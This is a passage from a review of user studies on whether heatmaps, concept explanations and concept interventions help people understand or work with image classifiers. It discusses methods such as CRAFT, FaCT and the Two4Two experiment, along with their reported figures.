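percentage points. People with images of the top species would be right about 83 per cent of the time and people with the alternatives about 76 per cent, while somebody who accepted every label would score 88.6. The alternatives are therefore most useful to someone who has to find errors and can afford to look again at many correct labels.

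Nguyen and colleagues did not include a group with only a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether the alternatives help more than a confidence score alone. In the 2022 study, people with only a confidence score judged 65.5 per cent of bird labels correctly, about the same as the 64.6 per cent here. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and participants were different, but it gives no sign that the alternatives help more.

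Software made better use of the same kind of images. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to estimate whether two photographs show the same species. For each of the classifier's ten most probable species, this network compared the photograph being classified with the most similar training photograph of that species, and its score was multiplied by the classifier's confidence in the species. If the classifier gives "Caspian tern" 0.5 and "elegant tern" 0.4, but the second network scores the comparisons 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36 and the label changes to "elegant tern". This raised the accuracy of their best ResNet-50 bird classifier from 85.8 to 88.6 per cent, although the combined system took about seven times as long to run.

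## Do concept explanations help people understand a classifier?

Most studies of concept explanations test only whether people recognise the concepts, which is easier to measure than whether they understand the classifier. People may not see what the images that illustrate a concept have in common. Someone who sees that they all show snow may still not know whether snow makes the classifier more likely to output "wolf", or what it will output for a husky in a snowy garden.

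The few tests of understanding have mixed results. Concepts helped people predict a classifier's output in some scenarios, but in another experiment people did worse with concepts than with a plain grid of images. When people worked alongside a classifier, the gains from concepts were small.

### Recognising a concept

Many newer methods find recurring patterns in a network's activations and show each pattern as an unlabeled row of images, so the viewer has to work out what the images have in common.

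De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, asked 72 people 18 questions each about concepts from two classifiers. Half the questions used concepts from LCBM, the researchers' own classifier, and half used concepts from an earlier one, BotCL. In the intruder questions, participants picked out which of five images did not belong to the concept. In the completion questions, they saw four images of a concept and chose another to go with them. In the naming questions, they described a concept in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". People did better with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25 per cent on the intruder questions and up to 64 per cent on the completion questions, and the names they gave those concepts were more alike.

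Tests like these can expose a useless concept, because nobody can learn anything from images that look like a random assortment. But someone could pass them without understanding the classifier. LCBM computes the score for class $i$ as a weighted sum over its concepts:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the classifier detects concept $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that concept for the class. The classifier computes new weights for every image, so the same concept can matter a lot in one photograph and little in the next. In one example, the classifier wrongly detected its concept for trucks in a picture of a turtle. The concept counted against "turtle", but the classifier still labelled the picture correctly. A participant who named that concept "trucks" would have answered correctly, but she could not have known from the name that the classifier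 would detect it in this picture.

A concept's name can also fit the images without describing what the classifier responds to. One of LCBM's concepts appears in pictures of animals on light backgrounds. People who call it "animals" and people who call it "light background" would expect different outputs for a truck parked on snow.

In a matching test in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, all from the same ImageNet class. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58 per cent with ACE, which groups similar image segments, and 34 per cent with a third method, MCD. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

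ConEx had an advantage in this test because its concepts start out as words. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and other software finds them in the photographs. People are likely to recognise concepts from such a list. But the list would probably omit a hospital tag that reveals the label, even if the classifier relied on it heavily. ConEx estimates how much each listed concept matters by hiding it and measuring how far the class probability falls, so it can't reveal a feature that isn't on the list.

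*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) relied on ratings to evaluate its classifier's concepts. The classifier contains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, and each entry serves as a concept. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten images that activated a concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than individual channels of a similar network without the dictionary.

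Each volunteer saw some of FaCT's concepts with heatmaps that marked where the concept appeared in each image, and others without. The heatmaps raised ratings by about half a point for concepts from early layers, which are often simple patterns such as curves. This gain may be partly an artefact, because the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so new raters would have scored these concepts higher on average even without heatmaps.

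FaCT also calculates exactly how much each concept adds to a class score. In one photograph, yellow accounts for 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". The volunteers did not have to use these figures, so the study doesn't show whether the figures help anyone predict or correct an output.

### Peekies and Stretchies

To test whether people understand a classifier, researchers need to know what it relies on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, therefore built their own image collection, Two4Two. Its images show two kinds of abstract animal, each made of eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has that pair moved outwards. The software that draws the animals also controls their colour, posture and background, and the shape of their blocks, which ranges from cubes to spheres.

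The researchers made two of these attributes misleading. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using colour. When it was clear, most Peekies had cubic blocks and most Stretchies had round ones. The background and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

They then trained a classifier, which was right on 96.7 per cent of test images, and changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs flipped the output in 41.7 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for colour, 3.9 per cent for block shape and 2.6 per cent for the background. Because the figures for block shape and background are close, the researchers also checked whether changing an attribute pushed the classifier's score in a consistent direction. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 if the score changes in exact proportion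 to the attribute and 0 if there is no such relationship. $R^2$ was 0.93 for the legs, 0.75 for colour, 0.31 for block shape and close to zero for background and posture. They concluded that the classifier relied on the legs, colour and block shape.

Participants had to say whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Sixt and colleagues asked this rather than whether the classifier was fit for use because people in pilot studies approved classifiers they knew to be biased. The researchers excluded 48 of the 240 people who completed the main study, mostly for copied text or serious misunderstandings, and analysed the answers of the other 192. Each participant saw one of three displays.

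The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. Anyone who can run a classifier can make such a grid without an explanation method, and a viewer can scan the columns for a change in colour or shape. In an earlier study with 43 people, only 49 per cent noticed that colour mattered, which confirmed that the grid left room for improvement.

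The second display showed counterfactual images, altered versions of an animal that get a different score. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ and can turn any such list back into an image. Its score is a weighted sum of the features, $f(x) = w^\top z + b$. Moving the features in the direction of the weights changes the score by a known amount:

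$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta f = \alpha\, w^\top w$$

Suppose positive scores mean "Stretchy", an animal scores −2, and $w^\top w$ is 4. A step of $\alpha = 1$ raises the score by 4, to 2, and the network can generate an image of an animal with this new score. Participants saw rows of these images, in which the legs gradually moved outwards while the colour and the blocks also changed.

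The third display showed automatically discovered concepts. The researchers split the activations of one layer into ten components and kept the five that correlated most with the classifier's score. For each of these five, participants saw rows of example images with the matching regions highlighted.

| Attribute | Did the classifier rely on it? | Image grid (% correct) | Counterfactuals (% correct) | Concepts (% correct) |
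|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

People shown concepts did far worse than people shown the grid, and worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Since the answer was either "relevant" or "irrelevant", the table also shows what they believed. About 81 per cent thought the background mattered, but only 32 per cent thought colour did. The concepts had led many of them to believe nearly the opposite of what was true of the classifier.

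The participants' written answers suggest why. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One looked for highlighted legs but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another pointed out that a highlighted animal could mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered. The highlights came from a grid of only 8 by 8 cells, so they may also have covered parts of the background.

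This is strong evidence against the display, but weaker evidence against concept explanations in general. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals so that attributes such as colour and shape occupy the same place, and predicted that the concepts would fail for this reason. The concepts also summarised the classifier poorly, since their correlations with its score were only 0.21 to 0.34. The concept group saw images arranged by concept instead of by the classifier's output, whereas a developer could look at both. People would probably have done better if the explanation had simply been the words "red" and "round blocks".

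People's overall results with the counterfactuals did not differ significantly from their results with the grid, although the counterfactuals helped them notice the legs and the colour. In the grid, colour was only loosely related to the columns, and many people dismissed it as soon as they found a blue Stretchy. A row of counterfactuals shows the same animal changing colour as its score changes, so the role of colour is harder to miss.

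The same property misled people about the background, which changed very slightly from image to image. Using a separate network, the researchers measured a change of 0.045 in the background, 0.440 in the animal's colour and 0.662 in its legs. Twenty-one of the 62 participants mentioned a change in the background, and 12 of them concluded it was relevant. They had read the images correctly but had no way to judge how small a change they could ignore. The yes-or-no question made this worse, because participants couldn't answer that the background mattered a little.

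### Adding "what" to "where"

The concepts in Two4Two were hard to use partly because participants saw little more than highlighted regions. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed to show both where the evidence is and what it is. In one example, a ResNet50 network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap shows which regions counted towards "shovel", but it doesn't explain the connection between an astronaut and a shovel. CRAFT split the evidence into two main concepts, each with its own region and example images from the class. The researchers describe one as dirt and the other as ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. The network had apparently mistaken the astronaut's trousers for ski pants.

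CRAFT treats the network as two parts, $f = h \circ g$. The first part, $g$, turns an image into activations, and the second, $h$, turns the activations into class scores. CRAFT collects the activations of many image crops from one class in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx U W, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. For example, a crop of someone clearing a driveway might be 0.7 of "ski pants" plus 0.4 of "dirt". Because no number is negative, concepts can only add to one another, which makes them easier to read than concepts that can cancel one another.

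*Sparks of Explainability* describes three further steps in CRAFT. If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT can split it into sub-concepts. It then estimates each concept's importance by varying how much of the concept is present and measuring how much the class score changes. Finally, it traces each concept back to the pixels to produce a separate heatmap for each. Two4Two's concept display had nothing like the importance estimates, so its participants could not tell a decisive concept from a trivial one.

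Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the train-then-test procedure that Colin and colleagues had used for heatmaps. CRAFT significantly improved the Utility score in two of three scenarios. This is better evidence of understanding than an intruder test provides, because participants had to use the concepts to make a prediction about an image they had never seen.

The result is consistent with Two4Two. Snow or ski pants occupy their own part of a photograph, so a crop can show them more or less alone, but any crop that shows a Peeky's colour also shows the shape of its blocks. Concepts shown as crops may therefore work for features that people can cut out of a picture and fail for features such as colour, blur or pose.

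Another method separates the evidence without searching for new concepts. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced the heatmaps in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment. Instead of passing the whole class score back to the pixels, they pass back only the share that flows through a chosen channel:

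$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\;\delta_j\; R_j$$

$R_j$ is the share of the score that has reached unit $j$, and $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the fraction of that unit's input that came from unit $i$ in the layer below. The switch $\delta_j$ is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for all others in its layer. Suppose a sparrow photograph scores 10, with 4 flowing through a channel that responds to streaks and 6 through other channels. An ordinary heatmap spreads all 10 over the bird. With the switch set to the streak channel, the heatmap spreads only the 4, perhaps over the crown. A viewer can then compare it with the heatmap for another channel.

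This works as intended only if each channel stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues assume this for simplicity, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that networks don't necessarily learn one interpretable concept per channel. If a channel responds to both streaks and wire fences, its heatmap will show the place precisely but leave the concept unclear, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

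CRAFT has a different limitation, according to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. It finds a separate set of concepts for each class, which makes it harder to see why a network confused two classes. For a basketball photograph that a network labelled "volleyball", CRAFT listed what looks like the same floor concept once under each class, without connecting the two. FaCT uses one set of concepts for all classes, and its explanation of a similar error showed that the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs had counted towards both labels. This seems useful for finding the cause of an error, although their user study did not test this.

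### How many concepts people can handle

An explanation that lists every concept a classifier uses may be too long to read. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, point out that existing methods use hundreds or thousands of concepts. In their studies with people, explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful.

Many methods exceed this limit. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier predicts 112 attributes, ConEx found 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, and some versions of FaCT use 16,384. Only a fraction of the concepts are active in any one image, so a viewer never has to read them all. But to predict the output for a new photograph, she would have to know which concepts will be active and how much each one counts. A classifier with fewer concepts is easier for a person to learn but may be less accurate. With only 30 concepts for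 200 classes, BotCL's accuracy was at most 34 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for an ordinary network. LCBM matched the ordinary network by letting each concept's weight vary from image to image, but this makes its output harder to predict.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also identify a reason why even a short, readable list may be wrong. Many methods work out which concepts matter by running the classifier on a separate collection of images, in which people have labelled the concepts. They found that different collections produced very different explanations of the same classifier. If grass appears mostly with dogs in one collection and mostly with cows in another, an explanation based on the first could link "grass" to the output "dog", and one based on the second could link it to "cow".

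The other problem is that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network can tell sparrows from other birds 95 per cent of the time but can detect streaked feathers only 70 per cent of the time, it probably does not recognise sparrows mainly by their streaks. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that a network can learn easily. Someone who just reads "sparrow, because streaked" cannot notice either problem, and an intruder test would not detect them, since people can recognise streaks.

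### Changing the concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its output from scores for named concepts, so a person can change a score and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this an intervention. Earlier work by Koh and colleagues showed that the classifier becomes more accurate when software replaces wrong concept scores with the true values. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people change the scores.

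Their first study involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". They could change each score with a slider, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the model's diagnosis updated immediately. One group also saw heatmaps.

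In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves based on a picture of the cards. Its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Half the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time. The others had a less accurate one, trained on cards with differently styled aces and sevens. Within each half, some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, some had concepts and sliders, and some had concepts, sliders and heatmaps.

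Furby and colleagues distinguish between using the sliders to correct the model and using them to explore it. Someone who thinks the model has misread a card can correct the concept by moving its slider to one end of the scale. To explore what the model depends on, they can move a slider back and forth and watch the output. The clinicians made 48 corrections and 45 exploratory changes. Players with the accurate model mostly explored, since there was little to correct. In both studies, people used the sliders less as they went on, perhaps because they were learning how the model behaved. But when the blackjack model got concepts wrong, players kept making about two changes per hand.

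However, only seven of the 12 clinicians and 23 of the 52 players who had sliders ever moved one. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, and 29 of the players' 243 altered the suggested move.

Seeing concepts made players agree with the model more often. With the accurate model, players chose the suggested move 79.8 per cent of the time without concepts and 84.5 per cent with them. With the inaccurate model, agreement rose from 70.4 to 73.9 per cent. The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a standard strategy guide.

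| What players saw | Accurate model (% best moves) | Inaccurate model (% best moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Move, concepts and sliders, which they did not use | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Move, concepts and sliders, which they used | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Move, concepts, heatmaps and sliders, which they did not use | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Move, concepts, heatmaps and sliders, which they used | 83.4 | 86.6 |

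Using the sliders did not improve accuracy significantly. With the accurate model, players who used the sliders did no better than players who saw only the suggested move. With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, perhaps because they were correcting misread cards. But this comparison involved few people, since each group had only about 13 before it was split by slider use.

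Seeing the concepts without sliders improved participants' accuracy (p = 0.042), by about six points with the accurate model and three with the inaccurate one. This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and the usual two-tailed test would give p of about 0.08. The groups with sliders also saw the concepts, yet most of them did much worse than the group with concepts alone.

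The clinicians were right 78.6 per cent of the time if they used the sliders and 78.0 per cent if they didn't. Those with heatmaps were right 81.7 per cent of the time, and those without were right 75.0 per cent of the time. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. All the clinicians saw concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts themselves helped.

Furby and colleagues also suggest that the sliders helped clinicians trust the model to the right degree. The model diagnosed 70 per cent of these photographs correctly. Clinicians agreed with its original diagnosis for 66 per cent of the photographs on which they moved a slider and for 82 per cent of the others. But they chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis, in which case the sliders didn't cause the lower agreement. Also, an agreement rate close to the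 model's accuracy doesn't show that clinicians agreed with the model when it was right.

People's changes usually made the concept scores more accurate, but except with the inaccurate blackjack model, the model's output mostly did not improve and often got worse. Furby and colleagues think the models weighted the concepts differently than people would. Partial corrections may also have contributed. A player who sees that her hand totals 17 and not 16 might switch on "17" but forget to switch off "16", which gives the model a combination that never occurred in training. Software that fills in all the true values would not make this mistake, so Koh and colleagues' result probably overstates what a person with a few sliders can achieve.

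Players' ratings of the explanations reflected little of this difficulty. Among players with the accurate model, those who saw no concepts rated its explanations 0.74 out of 1 on average on a standard questionnaire, and those who saw concepts rated them 0.78.

Giving people more control does not necessarily help with other explanations either. Furby and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and others in which some participants could choose which parts of an image the classifier should use. Those participants were right 72.68 per cent of the time, compared with 73.57 per cent for people with a fixed explanation, and they often agreed with the classifier whether or not it was right.

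People seem to do better when they change the classifier instead of a single output. A 2022 study by Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou tested a classifier on images that differed from its training images, for example in which concepts tended to appear together. Participants looked at examples and removed the concepts they considered misleading. The classifier then performed better than after random removals, and only slightly worse than after automatic retraining. Random removal is easy to beat, but the task suits named concepts well, because a person only has to recognize that a concept such as snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, and doesn't need to predict how the classifier will combine the concepts.

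## Why do heatmaps help with some tasks and not with others?

Heatmaps helped people predict the output of a husky classifier that relied on snow, but they did not help people judge dog breeds or guess ages. One possible reason is that heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is. Another is that some heatmaps are too complicated to read. A third is that heatmaps mainly correct the false assumption that a classifier processes an image as a person does. Each reason has some support, but researchers have tested the third most directly.

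### Counting results

Müller looked for patterns in 68 studies. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with a no-explanation baseline, 55.3 per cent found a benefit, 70.2 per cent found no effect and 29.8 per cent found a negative effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

These shares add up to 155 per cent because one study can have several results. In Sayres's study of retinal photographs, for example, heatmaps made doctors more accurate on diseased eyes and less accurate on healthy ones, so the study can count as both a benefit and a cost. The shares correspond to 26 studies with a benefit, 33 with a null result and 14 with a cost, which makes 73 results from 47 studies. Since each study can have at most three results, at least 13 studies had mixed results.

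The counts don't measure how much heatmaps help. Grad-CAM's gain of about 20 percentage points on huskies counts as one benefit, but a gain of two points in a single condition of another study would also count as one. A null result can mean that heatmaps had no effect or that the study had too few participants to detect one. Müller herself warns against drawing strong conclusions from the percentages.

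Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance. In the rest, a reported benefit may be a difference between two averages that could easily have arisen by chance. Müller included studies regardless of quality to cover as many conditions as possible. She suggests that later reviews could include only stronger studies and combine their results into an average effect.

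Counting studies also makes it hard to see which conditions matter. Results differed between explanation methods in 52.9 per cent of the studies, while the classifier's accuracy made a difference in only 20.6 per cent. But most researchers compared several methods and hardly any gave people more than one task, so Müller had to compare tasks across studies that also differed in their images, classifiers and participants.

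### Right and wrong predictions

Müller's main finding is that the benefits of heatmaps depend on both the task and whether the model is right. Heatmaps help with tasks about the model, such as predicting its output, mostly when the model is wrong, and with tasks about the image, such as making a diagnosis, mostly when the model is right. Müller considers this plausible because someone checking a model needs to notice that it has used the wrong region, while someone diagnosing a patient needs to find the right one.

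Part of the pattern could arise even if heatmaps contained little information. People usually expect a classifier to be right, so they already predict most of its correct outputs, which leaves little room for a heatmap to help. In decision support, people who accept more of the classifier's labels become more accurate when the labels are right and less accurate when they are wrong, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on dog breeds.

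There is also less evidence for the pattern than the size of the review suggests. Müller cites four studies for tasks about the model. One is about models that answer questions about pictures, and another is about developers looking for bugs. The other two come from one research group, which also proposed the explanation Müller gives for the pattern.

Müller cites the retinal study and several studies of learning as examples of tasks about the image. In Mac Aodha and colleagues' teaching experiment, every heatmap explained the true label, so the experiment couldn't show how heatmaps of wrong predictions would affect learners. Müller also includes Colin and colleagues' leaf scenario in this group, although its participants had to predict the classifier's output.

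Heatmaps did not help people predict errors on foxes, and in Shen and Huang's experiment they made people worse at guessing which wrong label the classifier had given. Müller attributes these exceptions to the type of error. If a classifier labels a husky a wolf because of the snow, the heatmap highlights the snow, which should not affect the label. If it mistakes one species of fox for another, the heatmap highlights the animal, just as it would for a correct prediction.

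The line between the two kinds of task isn't sharp. Müller describes two studies whose participants did almost the same thing. In one, they decided whether a word matched a fragment of an image, and in the other, whether to accept a model's label for an image. She classed the first as a task about the image and the second as a task about the model. Reclassifying a few such studies could weaken or strengthen the pattern.

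### Where the evidence is and what it is

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If so, heatmaps should be less useful the more alike the marked regions of the two classes look. A viewer directed to snow or grass can see what matters because the two look different, but a viewer directed to a fox's ears may not, because the ears of both kinds of fox look much alike.

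To check this, they took the patches that each attribution method marked as most important for each class and measured how similar the two classes' patches looked. The score is 1 minus LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual difference that approximates people's judgements, so a higher score means the patches look more alike. In the table, bold marks the heatmaps that significantly improved people's predictions.

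| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **0.241** | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | **0.282** | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | **0.285** | **0.286** | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | **0.411** | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | **0.334** | 0.378 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |

Heatmaps with lower similarity scores tended to be more useful. Across all 18 combinations of method and scenario, the correlation between similarity and the Utility score is about −0.75. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful once similarity passes a certain threshold.

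The Integrated Gradients result in the table contradicts a simple threshold. The method scored 0.411 on leaves, slightly higher than any method on foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions. The correlation also rests on only three scenarios, which differed in their images and classifiers as well as in similarity. The fox classifier's errors may have had no simple pattern to learn.

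The similarity score depends on the heatmap as well as the classes. On huskies, its correlation with usefulness is about −0.97, although all six methods explained the same classifier. This is likely because the better heatmaps marked the background, which differed between the classes, while the worse ones also marked the animals, which look alike. If so, the worse heatmaps failed because they marked the wrong places, and a high similarity score doesn't prove that people lacked information about what was there.

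A more direct test is to add the missing information and see whether people do better. CRAFT, which adds example images of each concept, improved people's predictions in two of three scenarios. Müller lists six studies that combined heatmaps with concepts and concludes that the combination was more helpful in all of them. But in one of the six, Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions, participants saw only heatmaps, so it can't support that conclusion. Müller also acknowledges that researchers often run such comparisons to show the advantages of their own new method.

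A related prediction is that a heatmap's accuracy should matter only if people need to be shown where to look. When people guessed ages, bad heatmaps did them no clear harm, presumably because they already knew to look at the face. Müller contrasts this with a study of visual quality control, in which people had to find faults. Misplaced highlights made them less accurate than no highlights, though the researchers simulated the highlights instead of computing them from a real classifier. Müller also describes an experiment in which experienced chess players chose moves. One kind of heatmap helped them a great deal, while two others marked too few or too many positions and made their choices worse.

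### Objects, rooms and landscapes

If heatmaps only show where the evidence is, they should work best when a single object determines the class. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues varied the type of image but kept the network and attribution methods the same. They used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Unlike a photograph of a lighthouse, a photograph of a desert has no single object that determines its class.

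The 24 participants in the first experiment saw a class name, such as "desert", followed by a photograph with 95 per cent of its area blacked out. They pressed a key to say whether the visible part matched the name. The visible part was the region that mattered most according to Grad-CAM, XRAI or other people. XRAI divides the image into segments and scores each one using Integrated Gradients. The regions from other people came from their eye movements or from outlines they had drawn.

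| Source of the visible region | Objects (ms) | Indoor scenes (ms) | Landscapes (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 881 | 980 | 1,006 |
| Drawn outlines | 850 | 985 | 974 |
| Grad-CAM | 980 | 938 | 987 |
| XRAI | 962 | 1,210 | 1,141 |

People responded much more slowly to XRAI's regions for indoor scenes and landscapes than for objects. With Grad-CAM's regions, their response times were similar for all three. For objects, they responded more slowly to either method's regions than to regions chosen by people. Müller and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that Grad-CAM's regions are easy to interpret for scenes but not for objects, and that the reverse is true of XRAI's. The response times in the first experiment support only part of this conclusion, because the two methods did not differ significantly on objects.

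In her review, Müller takes this study as evidence that heatmaps are more usable when a localized object defines the class. The response times suggest that this advantage depends on the attribution method. People also recognized objects faster than scenes when other people had chosen the regions, so lighthouses and windmills may be easier to recognize from a fragment than offices and deserts.

The experiment shows whether people can recognise the marked region, which they must do before they can learn anything from it. But someone who recognises a strip of sand as part of a desert may still not know how the classifier would label a beach.

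### Complicated heatmaps

A heatmap may also be too complicated for people to use. Hundreds of red dots across the picture are harder to describe than a single red blob on the snow. To test whether this could explain their results, Colin and colleagues measured how well each method's heatmaps compressed as JPEG files. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given picture. This length can't be calculated in general, but file size gives a rough estimate, because a smooth blob takes far fewer bytes to store than scattered dots.

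In the husky scenario, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful, and the correlation was strong. The results for leaves were inconclusive. Complexity could not explain the failure on foxes, since those heatmaps were not significantly more complex than the ones in the other scenarios. Colin and colleagues measured complexity by file size, which they note may not match how complicated a picture looks to a person.

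Colin and colleagues suggest another possible reason why the best method varied: the detail in a heatmap has to match the size of the feature. Snow fills a large area, so Grad-CAM's coarse blobs are good enough to mark it. The plain gradient breaks the same area into many small patches, and a viewer may not realise they all belong to the snow. On leaves, the classifier seems to have relied on veins or edges, which are too fine for Grad-CAM to mark precisely. This would explain why the plain gradient was one of the worst methods on huskies and one of the best on leaves. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new images.

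Other studies also suggest that simpler heatmaps aren't always better. In a study of bone fractures described by Müller, experienced radiologists were more accurate with detailed heatmaps than with coarse ones. For less experienced radiologists, the colours mattered more than the level of detail. Müller and colleagues report that, in another experiment, people classified image fragments more accurately when an attribution method had selected connected regions instead of scattered pixels. People seem to need enough detail to find the feature, but not so much that they can no longer recognise it.

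Colin and colleagues found no general relationship between how long people took and how useful the explanations were. If complexity were the main obstacle, people might take longer when a heatmap didn't help them. Participants trained with Grad-CAM did take longer on foxes, where it did not help, than on huskies, averaging 269 seconds and 169 seconds respectively. But they were fastest on leaves, at 155 seconds, where Grad-CAM did not help significantly either.

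### Expecting the classifier to agree

The remaining explanation involves belief projection. Before seeing a heatmap, someone who sees a barn in an image may assume that the classifier will also label it a barn. This assumption works well when the classifier is right, but it leads people to miss the classifier's errors, especially on images they find easy. Heatmaps could help by showing people that the classifier used a part of the image they would have ignored.

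In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 participants to choose which of two labels the ResNet-50 network had given each photograph. For example, the network had labelled a photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. For those, the options were the true label and the network's wrong one, so a participant who always chose the true label would have identified the network's label only a third of the time.

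Some participants saw heatmaps computed by a method mathematically equivalent to RISE. Some also saw two training images of each class. For one group, software chose images that should lead a simulated learner to the network's answer, and for another, the researchers chose images at random. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who saw both heatmaps and the images software had chosen.

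| Network's prediction | No explanation (% correct) | Heatmaps and chosen images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| All photographs | 49.8 | 55.0 |

People without explanations behaved much as belief projection predicts. They chose the true label for 85.3 per cent of the photographs that the network got right and 67.5 per cent of those it got wrong. With explanations, they chose the true label less often for both. The overall gain depends on how many of the photographs the network got wrong. If it had been right on 80 per cent of them, the same changes would have altered people's accuracy by

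$$0.8 \times (78.9 - 85.3) + 0.2 \times (44.0 - 32.5) \approx -2.8$$

percentage points. On these figures, the explanations help overall only if the network is wrong on more than about 36 per cent of the photographs.

More guessing can't fully explain the change. Guessing pulls accuracy towards 50 per cent, and accuracy started about twice as far from 50 on right predictions as on wrong ones. If guessing had caused the 11-point gain on wrong predictions, accuracy on right ones would have fallen by about 23 points, but it fell by only six. Still, the explanations may mostly have made people more doubtful about the network in general. People chose the network's label more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but that gap widened only from 18 to 23 points. The experiment had no control heatmap, so we can't tell whether any strange-looking overlay would have caused the same doubt.

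Yang and colleagues also found that, across all their groups, heatmaps significantly improved people's predictions when the network was wrong and worsened them when it was right. It made no significant difference whether the heatmaps used colours or blurred the unimportant regions. The well-chosen training images helped people predict the network's correct outputs better than random ones did, but did not significantly improve predictions of its errors.

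If belief projection is right, people should also miss more errors on images they find easy, and heatmaps should reduce this tendency. To test this, the researchers had seven other people rate how familiar they were with each pair of classes. When the classes were familiar, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct outputs and worse at predicting its wrong ones. Heatmaps weakened both effects. This is stronger evidence for belief projection than an average gain would be, because neither of the other two explanations makes a clear prediction about familiarity.

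### Photographs that fool classifiers

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on photographs that people identify easily but classifiers confidently get wrong. These photographs are unaltered, unlike the adversarial images in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The study assigned 160 people to four groups of 40. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw heatmaps, training images, or both. Each person predicted the network's output for 89 photographs, again by choosing between two labels.

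The percentages below follow from the published regression coefficients and apply to a typical participant and class.

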